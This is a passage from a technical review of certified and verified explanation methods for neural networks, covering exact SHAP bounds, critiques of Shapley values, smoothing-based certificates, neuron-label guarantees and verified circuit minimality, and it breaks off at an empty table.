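The 10% error is a share of the network's output, and a single feature's score may be much smaller. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would score about 1.7% of it, and an error of up to 10% could hide the sign of such a score. On one sonar input, a longer, 400-second run reduced the error to 1.13%, which is still large compared with an average share. With bounds this wide, we can identify a few dominant features but can't rank the rest.

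The number of features doesn't determine how hard it is to find tight bounds. Verified SHAP failed to find them on three datasets with fewer than 60 features: hepatitis C (28), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). The lung cancer network had only two layers of 4 neurons, compared with two layers of 32 in the sonar network. Wide initial bounds strongly predict a long search, so users can spot hard cases early.

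The most striking success was on an image of a handwritten 2, which Boetius and colleagues divided into an 8×8 grid. They scored each of the 64 blocks by its effect on the network's score for "4". The blocks have 2⁶⁴ subsets, more than 10¹⁹, but the algorithm found the exact scores in 34 seconds, and its bounds showed a recognisable pattern after 25 seconds. The search finished early because v(S) was constant across many subsets. The all-zero baseline probably helped, since digit images are mostly black and replacing a black block with black changes nothing.

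Most users estimate Shapley values by sampling instead. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the estimated scores. TreeMSR fits a model made of decision trees, then uses the samples to correct that model's errors. One run of either method is much faster than Verified SHAP but doesn't show how large its error is. On three datasets, both methods ran out of memory before matching Verified SHAP's accuracy.

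Repeating an estimator shows how much its answers vary. On the mushroom data, 100 repeats took 346 seconds for KernelSHAP and 895 for TreeMSR, while computing the exact scores took 25. On a credit-default dataset, 100 repeats took 123 seconds for KernelSHAP and 132 for TreeMSR, about the same as the 133 seconds for the exact scores. Ten repeats would probably give a fair idea of the spread in a tenth of the time. The estimators are still the practical choice for everyday use, but exact scores can be used to check them. Checked against exact scores, LeverageSHAP, a newer sampling method, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR's accuracy varied greatly between datasets.

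### A different baseline gives a different score

All of these bounds apply to one choice of value function. In the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, changing only the baseline can reverse the ranking of the two features for the same input, (1,1):

| Baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (0,1) | 3 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 2 |
| Average over (0,0) and (0,1) | 2.75 | 0.75 |

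Each row is exact, and none bounds another. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that a score over several baselines is the average of the scores for the individual baselines, which gives the last row.

A feature that already equals its baseline value scores 0, because replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with a person of average height and weight. If the baseline is the average person, both features score 0. An all-zero baseline would instead compare the person with someone of no height and no weight. With a black baseline, a black region of an image scores 0, even if that region is the gap that distinguishes one digit from another.

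Shapley values that fill in missing features from data, rather than from a single baseline, can be marginal or conditional. Verified SHAP bounds the marginal version, which takes the missing features from background inputs regardless of the fixed ones, so it can create combinations that never occur in reality. The conditional version uses only data that match the fixed features. This avoids unrealistic combinations but can give credit to features the model doesn't use.

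Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows this with the function y², which doesn't use x. In the paper's example data, x and y are usually small, and x = 5 occurs only when y = 5, so learning that x = 5 reveals that the output is 25. For the input (5,5), conditional Shapley values give x and y about 11.25 each, half of the difference between 25 and the average output of about 2.5. Marginal Shapley values give x zero. An auditor who used conditional scores to check whether a model uses a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that it does.

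### When irrelevant features get the highest score

Importance scores may conflict with the sufficient sets for the same prediction, even when everyone agrees on the value function and a verifier has computed the scores exactly. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. By the duality with contrastive sets, an irrelevant feature doesn't belong to any minimal contrastive set either. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examines whether exact Shapley values can give irrelevant features credit, and even rank them above relevant ones.

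Shapley values can give the largest score to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves this with constructed examples. One of its functions could describe an alarm with three sensors and a power switch. The alarm sounds if the power is on and exactly one sensor has failed. Suppose the power is on, all three sensors work, and the alarm is silent. The only minimal sufficient set is the three sensors, because while they all work the alarm stays silent whether or not the power is on. The power switch is therefore irrelevant to this prediction. But if all 16 combinations of settings are equally likely, each sensor scores −0.12 and the power switch scores 0.17, the largest score in absolute size.

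The switch's score comes from situations where not all inputs are known. If nothing is known about the sensors, the alarm sounds in 3/16 of all cases, and in 3/8 of the cases where the power is on. Shapley values average over many such situations, while sufficiency concerns only what guarantees the present prediction. In another of their examples, a relevant feature has a score of exactly zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no function for which an irrelevant feature gets the highest Shapley value. They don't show that such functions are common in practice. They also prove a weaker result, that an irrelevant feature outscores some relevant one in at least about 2²⁴⁷ functions of ten features. This is a tiny share of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, but they call their lower bounds loose, so the true share could be much larger.

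Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what a user takes a score to mean. The power switch does affect the alarm, so a non-zero score is correct as a measure of average effect. But the score is misleading if someone reads it as the reason the alarm is silent now, which is a natural way to read an explanation of a single prediction.

### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the fault lies in the usual value function and not in Shapley's formula. They use a small model with two yes-or-no features:

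| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1,1), the value of feature 1 alone guarantees an output of 1. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, while feature 2 has a Shapley value of 1/4. Fixing feature 1 raises the average output by 1/4 if feature 2 is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if feature 2 is already fixed, so its two contributions cancel.

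They fix this by setting v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the alarm example, each sensor scores 1/3 and the power switch scores 0. They prove that, with this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses the same function.

The new scores measure how often a feature completes a sufficient set, rather than how far it moves the output. They are also harder to compute, because every v(S) is now a yes-or-no verification problem. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the scores is NP-hard even for a class of logic circuits whose ordinary Shapley values have a fast algorithm. Verified SHAP doesn't cover this value function, and Boetius and colleagues leave such alternatives to future work. They acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP and say they aim to compute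 a widely used score exactly, not to defend its foundations.

Létoffé and colleagues also propose a change that takes less computation, which sets v(S) to the share of inputs that keep the same prediction when the features in S are fixed. They tested it on six small decision trees. The ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for between 4 and 15 inputs per tree, and the modified tool never did. But this change doesn't fix the alarm example, where it only reverses the sign of every score, so the power switch's score is still the largest in magnitude.

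### What a score can't reveal about nearby inputs

People often use importance scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. A rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of scores can't answer such questions reliably, even when computed exactly.

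The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

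A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline be 0, so completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Compare two models:

- Model A is f(x) = x everywhere.
- Model B is f(x) = 2 − x from 0.9 upwards, and a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 1.1) below that.

Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so both get a score of 1. But a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. Changing the baseline output f(0) would change the score without affecting either model's behaviour near x = 1.

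Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version under two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. In this example, the baseline is 0 and the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Then, for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that score.

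Therefore, no rule for reading the scores can beat guessing in the worst case. If a rule uses a feature's score to decide whether the model is rising or falling, its lowest success rate on rising models and its lowest success rate on falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. Tighter bounds on the scores don't help, because models A and B have exactly the same score.

A worst-case theorem can't rule out that training rarely produces such awkward models, and if the model is known to be linear, the scores do reveal its behaviour. But Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is wider. For a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they prove that under certain baselines the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used scores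 to predict the effect of small changes to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These experiments estimated SHAP by sampling, so some of its errors may come from sampling rather than from the scores themselves.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proves a positive result for scores for groups of features. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend testing the behaviour of interest directly by running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change to ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can change the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change faster than its input,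 about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A verifier can address the same question without sampling by bounding the output over every allowed change to those features.

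## What does a certificate based on random sampling prove?

A verifier must analyse all of a network's arithmetic, which takes too long for most large networks. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network many times, so it works at almost any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) made it a standard defence against small malicious changes to a classifier's input, and other researchers have since adapted it to explanations. But the guarantee covers a modified version of the classifier or explainer, and it usually holds only with a stated confidence.

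### A majority vote under noise

A smoothed classifier g is built from an ordinary classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often when random noise is added to every value in x. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose f gives class A to a share p of the copies, and p is more than half. If x moves a little, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so A's share of the vote can't fall far. In the worst case, moving x by a distance d lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A therefore keeps its majority as long as

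d < R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ = 0.15 and p = 0.75, the radius R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method uses a lower confidence bound estimated from a sample. If all of 100 noisy copies get class A, and we accept a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/100), or about 0.933. This gives a radius of only 1.5σ, even though every copy got the same class. With 1,000 copies that all get class A, the radius is about 2.5σ.

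The certificate does not cover the original classifier f. Suppose f outputs "stop sign" everywhere near x except in a tiny region around x, where it outputs "60 kph". Almost every noisy copy lands outside that region, so g outputs "stop sign" with a large certified radius, even though f misclassifies x. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use g in place of f, which requires running f many times per input and usually loses some accuracy.

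### Does the prediction survive when features are added?

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, applied smoothing to the features an explanation selects. They show the classifier only those features and set the rest to zero. In one of their examples, the classifier predicts "goldfish" from the quarter of a goldfish photograph that SHAP ranks highest, but revealing one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl". They call an explanation stable with radius r if revealing up to r more features never changes the prediction.

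Their smoothed classifier averages the original's class probabilities over many random masks, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. One more feature can affect the output only under the masks that keep it, so it changes the average probability of any class by at most λ. At worst, it lowers the top class by λ and raises the runner-up by λ. The prediction therefore survives up to

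r = (top probability − runner-up probability) / 2λ

additional features. With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, r is 2.4, so the guarantee covers any two features.

This argument doesn't require the masks to treat features independently. Xue and colleagues used that freedom to design 64 coordinated masks and compute the exact average over them. Their guarantee therefore has no failure probability, but it still covers only the smoothed classifier.

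The radius r is small because the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits r to at most 1/(2λ). Covering one additional feature requires λ ≤ 1/2, which hides at least half the image on average, and covering four requires λ ≤ 1/8, which hides at least seven-eighths. Accuracy falls as λ shrinks, and it fell most for ResNet-50, a standard image network. The bounds also appear to be very loose. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, they often found none until about half the input had been revealed.

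In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) replaced this all-or-nothing property with soft stability. Their stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a set of up to r more features, chosen uniformly at random from all such sets, is added to the explanation. They estimate the rate by drawing N sets and counting how many preserve the prediction. This needs no smoothing, so the result applies to the original classifier.

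Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of draws. The chance that the estimate is off by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2Nt²). To keep that chance below α, we need

N ≥ ln(2/α) / 2t².

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, the number of draws needed is ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 are enough. If 147 of the 150 preserve the prediction, the estimate is 98%, and we can conclude with 90% confidence that the true rate is at least 88%. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of features.

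Fewer draws are enough if all of them preserve the prediction. In that case, N draws show with confidence 1 − α that at most a share t of additions would change the prediction, if N ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − t).

| Error or exception rate t | Failure probability α | Draws to estimate the rate | Draws if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 | 459 |

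Jin and colleagues describe the unanimous version as a way to certify hard stability, which allows no exceptions, but their theorem still permits exceptions in a share t of cases. In their image experiments, the explanation contains 49 of 196 patches. There are 10,879 ways to add at most two of the other 147 patches. If exactly one of these changes the prediction, there is a 99.8% chance that 22 random draws will miss it.

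The stability rate at a large radius also depends very little on small additions. There are far more ways to add 70 patches than to add two, so at r = 100 nearly all the draws add between 55 and 92 patches. An explanation could have a high rate at that radius and still fail when someone adds a single patch.

The rate is still useful for comparing explanations. For image models, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input) had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods. For a language model, the differences between methods were less clear. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, often raised the rate with little loss of accuracy.

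### Does the explanation survive when the input changes?

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, smooth the explainer rather than the classifier. They make 100 noisy copies of the image and compute an attribution map for each, marking a pixel as "important" if its score is in the top K% and "unimportant" otherwise. They then count how often each pixel receives each label. If they can show from these counts that more than 75% of noisy maps would agree on a pixel, they certify it as important or unimportant. Otherwise they abstain.

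With σ = 0.15, the certified radius is 0.10, as calculated above. Within that distance, a certified pixel can't switch between important and unimportant, although its majority may shrink enough for the method to abstain. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius is small for an image with 150,528 values. It allows one value to change by 0.10, or about 650 values to change by one brightness step each.

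Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image networks at radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22. A larger radius requires more noise, so most methods abstained on more pixels. More noise also makes the networks perform worse on the noisy copies, so the explanations at larger radii are of less reliable predictions.

Abstention also varied greatly between explanation methods. For maps computed at the level of input pixels, the certification procedure certified the most pixels for RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network, came second. For Integrated Gradients and most other methods that work backwards from the output, the procedure abstained on nearly every pixel. When Anani and colleagues raised the required agreement from 75% to 95%, no pixel passed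 for any method, at least partly because the sample was too small. Even 100 unanimous votes can't establish a share above 93%.

### Certifying parts of a circuit

*Certified Circuits* applies the same idea to the set of examples that researchers use to find a circuit. The image experiments use 50 photographs of one class, such as crocodiles. A standard discovery method scores 3,840 channels (groups of units that respond to the same pattern) in the network ResNet-101 and keeps the highest-scoring share in each layer. The certified version deletes each photograph with probability 0.6, runs the discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a channel if it can show that the channel would appear in more than 95% of such runs and rejects it if it would appear in fewer than 5%. Otherwise it abstains, which also leaves the channel out of the final circuit.

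An edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph in the set. It can affect a run only if that photograph survives the deletion. If each photograph is deleted with probability q, all r edited photographs disappear with probability q^r, so r edits can change a channel's share of the runs by at most 1 − q^r. With q = 0.6, one edit can lower a share of 95% to no less than 55%, which is still a majority. Two edits could lower it to 31%, so the certificate covers one edit.

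*Certified Circuits* claims that the circuit itself stays unchanged, but its proof shows only that a kept channel can't become one that most runs exclude. Suppose the discovery method includes a channel unless one particular photograph is present. Before anyone adds that photograph, the channel appears in every run. Afterwards, random sampling keeps the photograph in 40% of the runs, so the channel appears in only 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the channel drops out of the certified circuit.

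The certified radius can be much larger for language. For GPT-2 small, the method certified the connections in circuits for three tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, against 8 to 59 edits. But each task had only 100 prompts, and the largest radii used a deletion probability of 0.99. At that rate, a run keeps one prompt on average and about 37% of runs keep none, so most runs include none of the edits, and the edits can't matter much. For images, a radius of 59 worked well only when the set grew from 50 photographs to 1,000.

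The preprint of *Certified Circuits* reported "up to 91% higher accuracy" with 45% fewer neurons. Both figures come from one comparison on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool image classifiers, using a discovery method that ranked channels by how strongly they responded. With certification, the accuracy of the method's circuits rose from 19% to 37%, a relative gain of 91%, and the share of channels they kept fell from 60% to 33%. The published version instead reports up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components. In its version of the ImageNet-A comparison, accuracy rose from 20% to 36%, and the share of channels kept fell from 40% to 33%.

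These accuracies don't measure faithfulness. Each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score perfectly on the crocodiles. The best certified circuits reached 94% on ImageNet-A, where the full network scored 7%, so on at least 87% of the photographs the circuit was right and the network was wrong. Such a circuit may be a good crocodile detector, but it doesn't reproduce the network's behavior on those photographs. Hadad and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a circuit's outputs stay close to the network's over a region of inputs.

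The stability results are more convincing. Across 40 runs of the method with different random deletions, pairs of circuits for the same class shared an average of about 97% of their combined channels. A plain majority vote over the same number of runs gave less accurate circuits than the 95% threshold, so averaging alone doesn't explain the benefit.

### Guarantees for neuron labels

Researchers also label single neurons with concepts such as "cat" or "signage". They run the network on a sample of images, score each candidate label by how well it matches the neuron's activity, and choose the best. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) bounds how much these scores can differ from those on all the images the sample came from. The bound assumes that the images are independent random draws and that the list of labels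 is finite.

If the score is the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, Hoeffding's inequality applies again. With m labels and n images, every score is within

√( ln(2m/α) / 2n )

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − α. For 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and α = 0.05, the error is at most 2.3 percentage points. The chosen label's true score is therefore at most 4.6 points below that of the best label on the list.

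The best label on the list may still be a poor one, even if its agreement score is high. In one of the paper's simulations, a neuron fires on 5% of images and a concept appears in 0.1%. The two agree on 95% of images, mostly because the neuron doesn't fire and the concept doesn't appear, but the concept appears in fewer than 2% of the images on which the neuron fires. A stricter score counts only images where the neuron fires or the concept appears. That leaves about 500 of 10,000 images, so the possible error for such a label grows to about 10 points.

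Yan and colleagues also measured how much the chosen label depends on the images by resampling the image set 100 times and repeating the labelling each time. For ResNet-50, a neuron's most common label was chosen in 79% of runs on average with one labelling method and 67% with another. For ConvNeXt, a newer image network, the figures were 28% and 54%.

They propose reporting the set of labels that together won at least 95 of the 100 runs, instead of a single label. They give a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right label, provided that the right label is on the list and truly scores higher than the others by some margin. Their proof treats the runs as independent, but all of them resample the same images, so an unrepresentative image set could bias every run in the same way.

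### Why a stable explanation can be unfaithful

The certificates for pixels and circuits concern explanation stability, which means that the explanation stays the same when the input or the set of examples changes slightly. Xue and Jin and their colleagues study prediction stability, which means that the prediction stays the same when more features are added to the explanation. Neither kind of stability guarantees that an explanation is faithful.

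Suppose a model outputs x₁ and an explainer always answers "x₂ is the important feature". Noise never changes the explainer's answer, so every vote is unanimous and the explanation is stable however far the input moves. But the explanation is wrong for every input, because the model doesn't use x₂.

Something close to this happened in Anani and colleagues' experiments. Two gradient-based methods, applied at the networks' final layer, had some of the highest rates of certified pixels because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers placed four images in a grid and explained the prediction for one of them, these methods' maps were no better than chance at locating the right image. The maps would still have looked faithful in the usual erasure test, because deleting the pixels they marked as important sharply reduced the network's confidence. The deletions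 probably had this effect because they left a disruptive pattern in the image.

Checking prediction stability would expose the explainer that always returns x₂, as long as revealing x₁ changes the prediction. But an irrelevant feature can still pass this test. Suppose an alarm sounds only if x₁ = 1, the input is (0, 1), and hidden features are set to zero. If the explanation is x₂ alone, the model receives (0, 1) and the alarm is silent. Revealing x₁ changes nothing, because its actual value is also zero, so the prediction is perfectly stable even though x₂ has no effect on the alarm. An explanation that includes every feature is also trivially stable, as Xue and colleagues point out.

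A faithful explanation can also be unstable. The earlier toy network outputs x₁ + x₂ where x₁ ≤ x₂, and 2x₂ elsewhere. At (0.50, 0.51), its output depends on both features, but at (0.51, 0.50), small changes to x₁ have no effect. An explainer that had to name the same features at both points would be wrong at one of them.

Stability still helps against manipulation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that tiny changes to an image can transform its attribution map without changing the prediction. Someone could use such changes to hide a model's reliance on a suspicious feature from an auditor. Within the certified radius, they can't make a certified pixel switch from important to unimportant. Stability also helps researchers who study circuits, because a component that enters or leaves the circuit when a single photograph is added or removed probably reflects the choice of examples. And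 if an explanation stays the same across small changes, the result of a separate faithfulness test is more likely to hold when another researcher repeats the analysis.

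## Can a circuit be proved to behave like the whole network?

The certificates in *Certified Circuits* do not establish whether a circuit computes what the network does. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to address that question.

### Varying the input or the patch

A patching test depends on the input and on the values that replace the removed components. Hadad and colleagues define one guarantee for each.

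A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the whole network's output for every input in a region Z, when fixed values, usually zeros, replace the activations of the components outside the circuit. Z consists of small boxes or balls around a few reference inputs.

A circuit is patching-robust if it stays within δ at each reference input x, whatever values the removed components take from a run of the whole network on some input z in the region. If h(z) stands for those values, the condition is

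|f_C(x, patched with h(z)) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) point out in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that this covers a continuous range of patches but only finitely many inputs. A combined version requires the circuit to match the network on every input in one region under every patch from another.

The toy network from earlier shows how far these can differ. It outputs a sum unit minus a difference unit, and the circuit keeps only the sum unit. If each coordinate varies by up to 0.1 around (0.7, 0.3), the difference unit ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, with a value of 0.4 at the centre.

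| What varies | Patch for the difference unit | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| The input | 0 | 0.6 |
| The patch | Its value on any nearby input | 0.2 |
| Both | Its value on any nearby input | 0.4 |

With δ = 0.3, this circuit is patching-robust but not input-robust.

### Comparing two networks with one verifier

Verifiers usually check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into one. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both from the same input layer, a construction they call a siamese encoding. The combined network has two sets of outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that they never differ by more than δ.

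The shared input makes the bounds tighter. On the unit square, the toy network and its circuit both output values from 0 to 2, so bounding each one separately only shows that they differ by at most 2. In the combined network, linear bounds can cancel the sum unit, which feeds into both outputs. This leaves only the difference unit, which is at most 1.

For patching robustness, the two halves receive different inputs. The full network runs on z, and extra wiring copies the activations of the removed components into the circuit's half, which runs on x. The verifier varies z and compares the circuit's output with f_G(x), which the researchers compute beforehand. The combined version needs three branches, one to supply the patches, one to run the circuit and one to run the full network for comparison. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) builds a similar difference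 network for the replacement networks used with language models.

### Four grades of minimality

The whole network always agrees with itself, so a guarantee of agreement is informative only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a network of six nodes joined by XOR (written ⊕). XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so two equal terms cancel. The nodes are

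- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six. The equal pairs cancel, which leaves x₂. A removed node contributes 0, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
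| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

Removing only v₂ or only v₃ breaks the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, because the two cancel each other out, but removing both does not. The paper gives {v₁, …, v₅} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes its output. The full network is a better example because it can lose v₆ but not v₁.

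Both {v₂, v₄} and {v₁} are exactly faithful, but the first recovers x₂ from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, while the second reads x₂ directly. Certifying faithfulness doesn't determine which circuit to choose, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such methods don't identify a unique ground-truth circuit.

The main search is greedy. It works like the deletion algorithm for input features, but it removes components, going from the last layer to the first. One pass over n components takes n checks. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality but can take on the order of n² checks. A binary search needs about log n checks because it removes whole blocks of the ordered list, but it guarantees only quasi-minimality.

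On the XOR network, the greedy search removes v₆ but no other node. Removing v₅ would leave v₄ with nothing to cancel it, and each later removal fails in the same way. The search returns five nodes, although one is enough.

### When adding a component breaks the circuit

Adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, {v₁} is faithful, but {v₁, v₂} is not, because it outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂. In contrast, fixing an extra feature never makes a sufficient feature set insufficient.

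Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. They prove that, for a monotonic test, one greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. They also prove that the combined test, which varies both inputs and patches, is monotonic if the patch region contains the input region and the reachable activations are closed under concatenation. Closure under concatenation means that if some components can take one set of values on one input in the region, and other components can take another set on a different input, then some input in the region produces both sets at once.

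Suppose a circuit passes and we add component c, which was patched before and now computes its own value. If closure holds, that value and the remaining patches together form a patch under which the smaller circuit already passed. The larger circuit therefore can't produce any output that the smaller one couldn't, so its worst error can't be higher.

However, exact closure is close to impossible in a network with several layers. If the components include the whole first layer, its activations determine those of the second. Closure would require every reachable first-layer pattern to occur with every reachable second-layer value, so the second layer would have to be constant over the region. All four networks in the paper's experiments have several layers of components, so none can satisfy closure exactly unless its later layers are constant. Closure usually fails within a single layer too.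 In the toy network, some inputs set the sum unit to 0 and some set the difference unit to 1, but no input does both.

Closure is sufficient but not necessary for monotonicity, so the combined test may still be monotonic in practice, though it isn't for the XOR network. For the circuit {v₁}, the patched values of v₂ and v₃ come from the same input, so they cancel and the circuit passes. For {v₁, v₂}, v₂ takes its value from the current input while v₃ takes its value from another, so they don't always cancel and the larger circuit fails.

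*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) gives some evidence on how far real networks depart from closure. Kadu and colleagues studied pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two larger language models. Changing the earlier layer's output often barely moved the later layer along the one direction they measured. Those pairs come close to closure, at least in that direction, but strongly connected pairs don't. The researchers also forced unusual combinations of outputs on two heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, so some combinations that the network wouldn't produce itself may do little harm. They call this result exploratory.

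Researchers could also enforce monotonicity by letting each removed component take any value within its interval bounds, independently of the others. But a circuit would then have to stay faithful under combinations of values that the network never produces, so it would probably need more components.

### Searching through blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than necessary, as {v₂, v₄} is. To look for the smallest faithful circuit, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are sets of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the test is monotonic, the blocking sets are exactly those whose removal from the full network leaves a circuit that isn't faithful. The smallest faithful circuit is then a smallest hitting set of the blocking sets, by the same duality that links sufficient and contrastive feature sets.

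The algorithm removes single components from the full network, then pairs, then triples, and records which removals break it. After each round it computes a smallest hitting set, which is a smallest set containing at least one component from every recorded removal. If the verifier confirms that this set is a faithful circuit, no faithful circuit is smaller. Otherwise, the set's size is a lower bound on the size of every faithful circuit.

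Hadad and colleagues ran this search on 50 images of digits, removing up to three neurons at a time from a 34-neuron network. Even at this small scale, each image needed thousands of verifier calls, which they spread over 14 parallel workers. Some circuits from the greedy search matched the lower bound, and the rest were larger.

Without monotonicity, a match doesn't prove that a circuit is the smallest. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full XOR network, so the smallest hitting set contains all five. These five nodes form a faithful circuit, and the greedy search returns the same five, but {v₁} alone is also faithful. The verifier separately checks that a circuit agrees with the network, so that guarantee still holds.

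### What certification adds, and what it costs

In the main experiments, Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of the greedy search, both with zero patching. The first removed a component if the circuit still matched the network on three test images of the same class. The second removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the circuit still matched the network throughout a small box around each of those images. They then ran the verifier on the first version's circuits over the same boxes. In the table, ε is the largest change allowed to each input value, and sizes are averages.

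| Dataset | Components | ε | δ | Size, tested | Tested circuits that held | Size, certified | Time, tested | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

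The guarantee held for every certified circuit by construction, so the informative results are the tested circuits' failure rate and the certified circuits' extra size and computing time. The certified circuits were modestly larger, from 2% for traffic signs to 26% for digits, but took considerably longer to compute. A certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes, and its guarantee covers the surroundings of only three images.

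The comparison probably understates how well testing can work, because the testing-based search used only the three original images, without altered copies. A search that also tried random or adversarial changes to the images would be a stronger baseline.

For patching robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with circuits that they had selected using zeros or average activations as patches.

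| Dataset | ε | δ | Zero-patched circuits that held | Mean-patched circuits that held | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
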